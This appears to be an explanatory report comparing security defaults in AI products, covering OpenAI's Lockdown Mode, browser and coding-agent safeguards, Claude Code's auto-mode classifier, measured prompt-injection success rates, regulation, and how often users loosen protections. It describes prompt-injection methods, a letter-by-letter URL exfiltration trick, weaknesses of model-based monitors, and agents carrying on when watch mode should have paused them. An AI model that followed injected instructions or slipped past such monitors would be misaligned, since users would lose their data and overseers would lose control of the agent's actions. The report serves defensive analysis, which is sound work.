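In *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the research and consulting firm Forrester objects to the physical keys. Companies have to buy them, ship them and replace lost ones. People with limited vision or dexterity may find them hard to use, and in some countries they may be impossible to buy, which would shut out legitimate defenders there. Forrester would prefer software passkeys that stay on one device, combined with continuous checks on how the account is behaving. It also points out that a key used only at login doesn't protect against a stolen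 session. This objection is easier to answer than the one about availability, because a software passkey used only at login has the same weakness. It supports adding continuous checks, but not replacing the physical key.

### "Elevated Risk" labels

On the day it announced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. The label warns people who are about to turn on a feature whose dangers the industry does not yet know how to address fully, but it doesn't restrict what the feature can do. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common of these dangers is prompt injection.

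Network access in Codex is the company's main example. The settings screen explains what will change, what risks this may bring and when the access is appropriate. A developer can also grant partial access by listing the sites Codex may contact and the types of request it may send. Allowing access to one documentation site loosens the restrictions much less than allowing access to the whole web, and the developer makes that choice while looking at the warning.

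The label comes with legal terms that users could easily miss. OpenAI offers labelled features on an "early access" basis, outside its usual promises about its services, and says people should turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. This shifts some of the responsibility to the user, which is reasonable for a professional developer but less so for someone who has never heard of prompt injection and follows a "Learn more" link while trying to get a task done.

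OpenAI says it will remove a label when advances in security have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". OpenAI decides when that has happened, and it has not published a test that a feature must pass or a rate of successful attacks that it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a label was removed because the feature became much safer or because OpenAI became more comfortable with the same risk. Publishing even a rough threshold would help them judge.

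### Other companies

No other major AI company appears to offer a direct equivalent of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Microsoft came fairly close in October 2025 with a preview that let its Copilot assistant act inside the Edge browser. Microsoft's *considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) says the default "Balanced Mode" let Copilot work only on a selected list of sites and any others the user approved. An optional "Strict Mode" ignored the list and asked the user to approve every site. Strict Mode counts as a hardened mode because it was opt-in and left fewer routes for data to enter or leave, but it relied on the user's judgement at each site. With Lockdown Mode, OpenAI has made most of those decisions in advance. Microsoft's more recent help page, *Browse with Copilot*, explains how users can block Copilot from specific sites. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* says that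 in workplaces, administrators draw up the list of permitted sites.

Anthropic does not seem to have a named lockdown mode for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three permission levels for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. In "Manual", Claude asks before each action. In "Auto", it keeps working while a safety review blocks actions that look unsafe. In "Skip", it acts without asking and without a safety review. Manual is the strictest, but it disables no features and relies on the user's attention to catch unsafe actions.

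Administrators can also set lists of permitted and forbidden sites, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, and a forbidden site stays forbidden whatever the other settings are. For organisations with sensitive data, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* recommends a restrictive list that limits Claude to approved tools. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the extension is off until an owner turns it on. A company could combine these controls into something like OpenAI's workplace role, but a freelance journalist with a personal account has no administrator to do this.

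Perplexity does not appear to have a hardened mode either, though users of its Comet browser can create a partial one. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025) describes a panel that lets them block the assistant on particular sites or turn off its web actions entirely. The second option is similar to losing agent mode in ChatGPT.

Google has hardened modes for accounts and for Android phones, but apparently none for its Gemini assistant. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* presents the protections as measures that the company applies itself. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't fix indirect prompt injection once and then forget about it. Gemini users who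 are worried about it can disconnect apps or avoid certain tasks.

The remaining hardened mode from a large AI company is Meta's strict account settings, which protect WhatsApp users from strangers' files and calls. Meta didn't build these settings to stop prompt injection.

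## What do AI products protect by default, and what do the rules require?

People who haven't turned on a hardened mode depend on the product's default protections. The large AI products now have many of these, and they vary a lot in who can loosen them. For example, a ChatGPT user can click past a warning about a link, but an adult whom ChatGPT misidentifies as a teenager has to prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

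### Links and sandboxes in ChatGPT

The address check in the holiday-flats example is part of a mechanism OpenAI calls Safe Url, which also covers the searches and page visits ChatGPT makes during deep research. Safe Url checks whether something the assistant learned from a conversation is about to reach an outside party. If so, ChatGPT either asks the user first or has the model try something else, as it does with unknown web addresses. Canvas programs and apps inside ChatGPT are similarly protected by a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Any unexpected communication triggers a request for the user's consent.

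OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses the injected request. Safe Url is for attacks that fool the model. Users can still open a link after the warning, but the attacker can no longer take the data without giving them a chance to notice.

An attacker could still publish one web page for each letter of the alphabet, wait until the crawler has indexed them all, and have the assistant visit them in the order that spells out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, because most secrets repeat some characters. It also warns that a developer at OpenAI may build a new feature without knowing that the check exists.

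### Browser agents

An agent that controls a browser can do harm even on a legitimate website, for example by pressing "buy" in an online shop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make their agents stop before some actions, but they differ in which actions they chose and how they enforce the stop.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations before high-impact actions, monitoring for prompt injections, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. When a task needs a login, the user takes over the agent's browser, and the system takes no screenshots while the user types the password. Individual subscribers can use agent mode immediately, but in an Enterprise workspace it is off until an owner turns it on. The owner can then limit it to certain roles. Companies therefore start with a stricter default than individuals, who are less likely to have anyone advising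 them on security.

Default protections are hard for users to check because they are invisible until something triggers them. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey of OpenAI said that watch mode in Atlas, the company's browser, would pause the agent if the user moved away from a sensitive tab. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tried this on GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent carried on both times. Two attempts just after launch are weak evidence of how the feature works now. OpenAI closed Atlas in July 2026 and moved its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026).

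Atlas's agent could work "logged out", without access to any of the user's accounts, and Stuckey recommended this whenever a task didn't need them. An agent in that state has little private data to steal. But OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* presents logged-out mode as an option, so people who never read the advice had no particular reason to use it. Willison praised the mode but thought it unfair to leave such decisions to almost any user. Whatever the user chose, the agent couldn't download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer.

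*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several successive barriers in Google's design for Gemini in Chrome. For example, the hidden lines on the holiday-flats page might tell the agent to open the user's bank site and copy the balance into a web form.

1. A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. A bank has nothing to do with summarising a page about flats, so the function should keep it off the list.
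2. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's text, so the hidden lines can't address it directly.
3. Chrome compares the site with a list of sensitive ones, including banks and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent goes there.
4. If the agent composes a web address by itself, Chrome only allows it if the address is already public, much as ChatGPT does.

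Ordinary software enforces the third and fourth barriers. The critic is a model and can make mistakes, particularly because it has less context than the agent it supervises. An attacker might still get the agent to propose something harmful that looks reasonable in a short description. Google's first version of the gating function also kept a single list of sites where the agent could read, click and type, while the full design has a separate list for sites it may only read.

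According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission before it makes a purchase or sends a message. This protection also depends partly on a model recognising when to ask. Google tests these protections with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches, but Parker doesn't report how often the automated attacks succeed.

Claude in Chrome restricts purchases more tightly than routine steps. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from buying things, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, whatever the user has permitted. Claude must also ask before it types sensitive information into a page or grants another service access to an account. Anthropic blocks adult and known piracy sites, and requires permission before Claude visits financial ones. For everything else, the newer version of the side panel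 starts in Auto. The panel saves any change for later sessions, so a user who clicks Skip once can go without the safety review until they change the setting again.

The list of prohibited actions also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which in effect bans following prompt injections. No ordinary program can enforce this ban, for the reason David C gave, so it depends on the model's judgement, although the same list includes limits that software could enforce.

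### Coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a developer's own computer, where a hijacked agent could read passwords, delete work or publish private code. By default, OpenAI's Codex protects against this with a sandbox, while Anthropic's Claude Code relies mostly on a second model that reviews actions.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs have no network access by default and can only change files in the current project and temporary folders. The computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if an injected instruction misleads the model. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one where the version-control program Git keeps its records. Git can run scripts stored there, so an agent that could edit them might plant a command that runs later outside the sandbox. Codex asks the developer when it needs to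 go beyond these limits.

Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of fetching live pages. Every Codex user therefore gets a restriction similar to one that ChatGPT users get only in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI probably judged that programmers need fresh web pages less often, or that an agent running on their own machines could do more damage.

The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers first goes online to install the software a project needs, with any passwords or keys available. The system then removes those secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts work.

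A developer can loosen most of this easily. One line in a settings file gives commands network access, which is unrestricted unless the developer turns on a second feature that limits it to listed sites. Another option, nicknamed "yolo", removes the sandbox and the approval questions and switches web search to live pages, so a developer who only wanted fewer interruptions loses other protections too. OpenAI lets company administrators prevent this by requiring the sandbox for everyone.

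Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its user before most actions that changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a model called the classifier reviews actions instead. In October Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most Claude apps. By November auto mode was the default for ordinary interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

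The classifier doesn't review most file reads and project edits. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the proposed command but not the contents of files or web pages, so that hostile text in them can't influence it directly. Google's critic uses the same idea. Anthropic lists what the classifier blocks by default, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside addresses and deleting cloud storage in bulk. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

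Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people who see hundreds of permission questions stop reading them, and it reports that users approve 97% of them. It also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission question with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more questions.

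The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, so 13.6% is probably too low for a developer who could lose real work. But this is unlikely to reverse the result, because the gap is so large. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is less convincing because users chose their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work.

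Willison, writing in March 2026 when auto mode was new, remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI and wanted a deterministic sandbox by default. For example, auto mode let Claude install the software packages a project lists, so it would not have stopped an attack that same day through LiteLLM, a popular package. Claude Code has a sandbox that can run alongside auto mode and initially gives commands no network access. But if the sandbox can't run on a computer, Claude Code runs without it unless someone has changed a setting to require it. Anthropic's engineers regard sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

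In its experiment, Anthropic compared auto mode with a person clicking through prompts, and auto mode did much better. Anthropic didn't compare auto mode alone with auto mode inside a sandbox, which is the comparison Willison would want.

Claude Code has unusually detailed rules about who can loosen its protections. Users can switch between the ordinary modes with a two-key shortcut, but the mode that skips all checks is available only after they request it in a start-up command or a settings file. A settings file inside a project can't turn on that mode or auto mode, presumably to protect developers who download a stranger's project, since the stranger could otherwise choose their security settings. Administrators can set the starting mode or ban auto mode.

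Users can also tighten auto mode with plain-language instructions. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block uploads to the shared code repository. But the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule doesn't have this problem and applies in every mode.

Scripts that run Claude Code unattended now start in Manual mode if the developer hasn't chosen a mode. Since nobody is there to answer questions, the software blocks anything the developer hasn't approved in advance. This is inconvenient when a script fails overnight, but it is a sensible default for unattended use.

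### How often do attacks still succeed?

The most useful recent figures come from a test of Claude Code and Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios containing hostile text meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or phish for passwords, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

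| Product and setting | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automatic review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The Codex row with automatic review shows an opt-in setting. According to OpenAI's documentation from around the same time, Codex sends approval questions to the user unless someone turns automatic review on. OpenAI had just released a new version of the reviewer when Anthropic published the results.

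The testers tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT. They also gave both products the same simple browser tools and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the complete products.

These results provide little evidence of what auto mode adds, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack even without permission checks, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out occasional successes, especially since ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent attacks.

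In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions to see which ones it missed. Anthropic improved the classifier using some of these examples, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the share of harmful actions that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

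The improvement since 2025 is still large. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Anthropic's first safeguards for its browser extension had cut successful attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. Later tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but that can hardly explain a fall of this size since 2025.

### Starting settings on developer platforms

Many AI products are assistants that developers build around a model rented from a large platform. As users of that platform, these developers may assume that its filters are already on.

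In 2025 the three biggest platforms had different default settings. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filtered violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content at a medium level, and checked users' prompts for jailbreaks. Its detector for indirect prompt injections was off until a developer requested it. Google's Gemini API left its adjustable content filters off for the newest models, although developers could not remove some protections, such as those for child safety. Google offered screening for prompt injections through a separate service, Model Armor, which developers had to set up. Amazon Bedrock had content filters and a detector for prompt attacks, but applied them only after a developer created and attached a "guardrail".

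Microsoft's arrangement looks backwards from the user's point of view, because the detector that protects users was the one that was off. This is partly because a detector for indirect attacks works best when the developer marks which text came from outside, which the platform can't do reliably by itself. Many simple chatbots also never read outside text. But a developer who later connects one to an inbox creates the risk and may not remember the setting. Platforms revise these settings often, so developers need to check them for the model and service they use.

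### A stricter ChatGPT for suspected minors

OpenAI's age prediction is also a default protection, though it deals with unsuitable content instead of attackers. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the person is active and the person's stated age to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the model puts the user under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies teen protections that reduce graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. OpenAI says it also defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age.

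A new age prediction can move an adult into ChatGPT's teen version even if they gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. They can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that, depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the image. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. A teenager can't leave the teen version until they turn 18, although a parent with a linked account can change some settings.

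Loosening this protection therefore requires evidence, not just the click that is enough for most of the others, because a teenager would click too. The system may wrongly flag many adults as minors even if the model is good. As an illustration with invented numbers, since OpenAI's descriptions don't include error rates, suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, and the model flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. A third of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults. An adult who is unwilling to send a selfie or an identity document can keep using ChatGPT, but only with the teen protections on.

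Age prediction also shows that OpenAI is willing to infer from behaviour which users need a stricter version and give it to them without asking, whereas Lockdown Mode is opt-in.

### What CISA recommends

The companies chose nearly all these defaults themselves. The best-known official advice on secure defaults is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries in April 2023 and expanded that October. The advice calls a product secure by default if it resists the most common attacks at no extra charge and without the customer having to do anything. CISA compares this to seat belts, which come with every new car. The advice explicitly covers AI systems and models.

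CISA is sceptical of optional settings in general because each one gives the user something more to think about. It would prefer the secure option to be built into the product, with no setting at all. For administrators' accounts, CISA wants a second sign-in step to be opt-out, with repeated reminders for anyone who hasn't set it up.

Its most original proposal is to replace the "hardening guides" that many manufacturers publish for business software, which list changes that make a product safer. Customers often don't know these guides exist, and attackers can use them to find weaknesses in products whose owners haven't made the changes. CISA wants manufacturers to make the changes before shipping and publish a "loosening guide" instead. This would explain, in language a senior executive can understand, which protections a customer might need to turn off and what risk each change brings.

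OpenAI's documentation for Codex already comes fairly close. It starts from a restricted state, explains how to loosen each restriction, and points out that the riskiest settings have words like "dangerous" in their names. The "Elevated Risk" label gives a similar warning on screen. The instructions for Lockdown Mode instead explain how to make a looser product safer. That isn't necessarily a breach of CISA's principle, under which products should protect against the most common threats. OpenAI can argue that its ordinary defaults do this and that only a few people face the other threats.

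The "no extra charge" condition is harder to apply to AI. A seat belt costs nothing each time a driver wears it, but a safety check by a second model uses computing power every time it runs. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for auto mode's checks in Claude Code when it made the mode their default. Business customers who pay by use could still pay for some checks in November 2026, and in Claude in Chrome, auto mode uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes. Some customers will turn safety checks off if they have to pay for them on every action.

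Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described CISA's secure-by-design guidelines as voluntary, but reported that observers saw them as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of making software companies liable for insecure products.

### British and European rules

The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is also voluntary. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. In the most relevant provision, an AI system should receive only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job, which is the reasoning behind Codex's sandbox. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Many provisions in these texts use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to follow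 them or have promised to in a contract. Neither the code nor the standard lists protections that an AI assistant must have on by default.

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "data protection by design and by default", has been binding since May 2018. It requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can access it. A product may not make someone's data available to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some action. A chatbot that published every conversation unless the user objected would clearly violate this rule. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

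Article 25 gives less guidance on whether an assistant may remember conversations or use them for training by default. It limits data to what each purpose needs, but the company defines the purposes, subject to the GDPR's other rules, so the answer depends heavily on how the company justifies them. The article also mainly covers what an organisation itself does with data. Article 32 covers protection against thieves, and it requires "appropriate" security without prescribing particular defaults.

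The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell "products with digital elements" with a secure-by-default configuration. The term covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Users must be able to restore the product to its original state. Automatic security updates must be on by default where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different defaults, but only for a tailor-made product. Breaking these requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

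The Act became law in December 2024, but the requirement for secure defaults applies only from December 11, 2027. A product already on the market by then is exempt until the manufacturer substantially modifies it, which may happen soon for AI products. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

How far the Act will reach into AI services is less certain. Browsers such as Chrome and apps installed on a phone or laptop are clearly products under the Act. A company's servers count as part of its product if the company is responsible for their software and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without them, so the Act should cover the model behind the ChatGPT app. It may not cover ChatGPT when someone uses it only through the website, even though the model and the risk of prompt injection are the same.

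The Act also doesn't define a secure default for an AI agent. Manufacturers must decide this from their own risk assessments, guided by technical standards. A regulator could reasonably ask why a browser agent starts with access to all the user's logged-in accounts. It would be harder to argue that the Act requires something like Lockdown Mode for everyone, because the manufacturer could reply that most of its customers don't face the attacks the mode is for.

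## How many people turn optional protections on, or default protections off?

A manufacturer that makes a strict mode optional relies on the people who need it to turn it on. Uptake is the share of a stated group of users who have a protection switched on, and it can vary greatly depending on the group. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and a million of them have turned on its hardened mode. Uptake among all users is 0.1%. If two million users are at serious risk, and 200,000 of them are among the million who turned the mode on, uptake among at-risk users is 10%. That is still low, because 1.8 million people who need the mode don't have it on.

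The number of people who know about the mode also matters. If only 20 million users of this imaginary chatbot had seen the switch, uptake among them would be 5%. The company should then advertise the mode before concluding that people don't want it.

### Hardened modes

The most useful figure for Apple's Lockdown Mode would be the share of spyware targets who have it on, but outsiders don't know that share. Without it, the mode's clean record against spyware is hard to interpret. If uptake is low, as Mader and colleagues suspected, people at risk may never have heard of the mode, may have decided it was too disruptive, or may have tried it and given up after a week. Apple would need to publicize the mode to fix the first problem and make it less disruptive to fix the other two.

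Totals for OpenAI's settings would also be hard to interpret. The number of ChatGPT accounts in Lockdown Mode would include people who chose it, employees whose administrators assigned it, and people who turn it off for half their chats. A total for Advanced Account Security would include security professionals who must enrol to keep their special access, and their enrolment is no evidence of how attractive the setting is to a journalist who is free to choose. Google's Advanced Protection Program presumably attracts many careful people whom nobody is attacking, so its membership could grow quickly without reaching many more dissidents.

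A company could publish more useful numbers without identifying anyone, such as how many people chose to turn a mode on and how many of them still had it on a month later. To estimate uptake among at-risk users, it would probably have to work with groups that already know them, such as press-freedom organisations.

### Two-factor sign-in

The best-measured optional protection is two-factor sign-in, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Twitter, now X, reported that 2.3% of active accounts had at least one method turned on in the second half of 2020, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). X's *Account Security* gives 2.5% for the next six months and 2.6% for the second half of 2021. At that rate, it would take about another 25 years to reach 10%.

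These figures count a senator's account and a rarely used one equally. Uptake may have been far higher among politicians and reporters, but the published totals aren't broken down by type of user. X said it would like other organisations to publish similar statistics, which would make comparisons like the ones below much easier.

Microsoft had similar trouble with its business customers. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) reported that, by the most optimistic measurement, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered a two-factor check, despite Microsoft's "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, thought small businesses mainly wanted to get their email working and would not look at security settings until they were hacked. Administrators usually make this decision for their organisations, so a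 few inattentive administrators can leave thousands of employees unprotected.

In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for new tenants (a tenant is an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud). The defaults require everyone in the tenant to register for two-factor sign-in, and they block older programs that don't support it. By January 2020 they were on in more than 60,000 new tenants, and over 5,000 other tenants had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, a Microsoft tool that lets administrators write their own sign-in rules. Those rules can be stricter than the defaults, so opting out did not always weaken protection.

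The pattern continued as the programme grew. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, counted more than 30 million organisations with the defaults on and reported that most of them left them on. An undated Microsoft page gives a retention rate of 94%, in connection with 20 million customers on free tenants. Customers on free plans are probably the least likely to have a security team that chooses its own settings, so the rate for large companies may be lower. The 94% is also not directly comparable with the earlier 9%, since the first figure counts customers who keep a setting and the second counts people who encounter a check. But the difference is so large that the choice of measure is unlikely to explain most of it.

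In 2022 Microsoft extended the defaults to older tenants and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators received a notice when they signed in, and could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out. Their users then had 14 days to register. Microsoft started with organisations that had never used the defaults or Conditional Access and did not rely on the older programs, which was sensible because the change was least likely to disrupt them.

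Google also turned on protection by default for ordinary users. In October 2021, its post *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* set out plans to automatically enrol another 150 million users in two-factor sign-in by the end of the year and to require it for 2 million YouTube creators. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had passed both numbers. Kim does not say how many people later turned it off, so we can't compare Google's retention rate with Microsoft's.

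*Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) later reported that 70% of Google users were protected by a second sign-in step, thirteen years after Google first offered the feature to consumers. That share is far higher than Twitter's, but it presumably combines people who chose the protection, people whom Google enrolled and people who had no choice, so it does not measure the effect of the default alone.

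Google nevertheless decided that 70% was not enough for Google Cloud, where a stolen account can expose a whole company. It planned to make two-factor sign-in compulsory during 2025, first for people who sign in with a password and later for those who sign in through another organisation's system. Meta's Facebook Protect programme had already made it compulsory for some people at high risk.

### Did the defaults reduce break-ins?

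Kim reported that automatic enrolment had produced a 50% fall in compromised accounts "among those users", which sounds like a comparison of the same accounts before and after. However, 9to5Google quoted Google at the time as comparing the accounts with "those not enrolled", and SC Magazine also took the result to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. The two comparisons are open to different errors.

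A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new protection from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. For example, Google may have become better at spotting suspicious logins, or a large criminal group may have moved on to other targets. Either change would have reduced break-ins even without enrolment.

Comparing enrolled with unenrolled accounts avoids this problem, since both groups face the same criminals at the same time, but the groups may have differed from the start. Google enrolled accounts that were "appropriately configured", according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022), rather than choosing them at random. An account with up-to-date recovery details probably has a more careful owner than an old account with a reused password, and careful owners would have had fewer break-ins even without being enrolled.

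Google could have solved both problems by enrolling a random half of the eligible accounts at once and the other half three months later, then comparing break-ins between the two halves during those three months. It was already enrolling people in stages, so this would have delayed protection for very few of them.

Microsoft's main result, reported by Weinert, is that organisations with security defaults had 80% less compromise than the overall tenant population. That population includes large companies, which may attract more attackers, so the defaults may not account for the whole gap. It also includes the protected organisations themselves, which makes the gap smaller than it would be in a comparison with only unprotected organisations. It is hard to say which distortion is larger.

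There is better evidence that the second factor works. Weinert found that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts did not have one, though the significance of that figure depends on how many users did. If about 9% of users had a second factor and it did nothing, about 9% of hacked accounts should have had one too. The actual share was below 0.1%, which implies that the risk for protected accounts was about 99% lower. Some of this must be due to more careful users and administrators, but carefulness alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

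Microsoft saw no sign of a mass departure after it introduced a minimum security standard for its consumer accounts, such as those for Xbox and Hotmail. This may reassure companies that worry compulsory security drives customers away. The standard included registering a second factor, and between 2014 and 2019 the rate at which people kept their accounts rose by more than 10%. One likely reason is that people who forgot a password could now get back in. The share who recovered an account without help rose from under 20% to over 90%. This is another before-and-after comparison, and it covers several changes at once.

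### Parental controls and teen settings

Parental controls face an extra obstacle because two people have to agree to use them. OpenAI made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users in September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts is optional and requires both to take part, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported at launch that teenagers could also turn the controls off.

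Figures from social media companies suggest what to expect. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept its default restrictions. These teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the 97% partly reflects how many asked and how many parents agreed, and it doesn't measure what teenagers want.

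OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's automatic teen version in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* notes that the "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default and that teenagers can't turn it off. The share of teenagers in this version who keep the setting on would therefore be meaningless. A more useful figure would be the share of teenage ChatGPT users who are in the teen version.

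Uptake figures based only on accounts marked as teenagers' probably leave out some teenagers who gave a false age. An institute at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, registered test accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None switched to the teen version of OpenAI's chatbot, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The system may catch more real teenagers, because their accounts give OpenAI's age prediction a longer history to work with.

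A protection can also be on but do little. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers, but the institute found that a teenager can leave the mode by deleting the prefix "@study". The institute's testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and then explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking and alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended too early, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account in the evening may get no warning that night, although the family would already count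 towards uptake.

The same Reuters report covers OpenAI's first published figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, including one on the break reminders that ChatGPT shows during long sessions. In nearly half of the teen conversations with a reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work. However, some of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, and it is impossible to tell how many without a comparison group of similar chats that had no reminder. The figures also don't show how many teenagers have a linked parent.

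### What Claude Code users turn off

Coding agents provide the best evidence on loosening, because Anthropic has published detailed figures on how developers weaken the protections in Claude Code. Most of the figures describe the time before August 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called that default "purposefully conservative" and admitted that it prevented developers from starting a large task and walking away. Developers had an obvious motive to loosen it, and many did. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that:

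- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode, or had clicked "don't ask again" when Claude wanted to run a shell command, which is an instruction typed directly to the computer's operating system.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that approved some shell commands in advance. This share, measured in June, was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

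The 62% is so much higher than the 25% partly because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once.

An approval rule can be harmless, such as one that only lets Claude run a tool for tidying the layout of code. But many users wrote a rule that approves anything run by Python, a programming language. A Python program can delete files or contact a server, so this rule permits almost as much as having no checks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It is not entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed nearly all the protection. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all users did so. Many of these developers probably thought they were only avoiding a few tedious questions.

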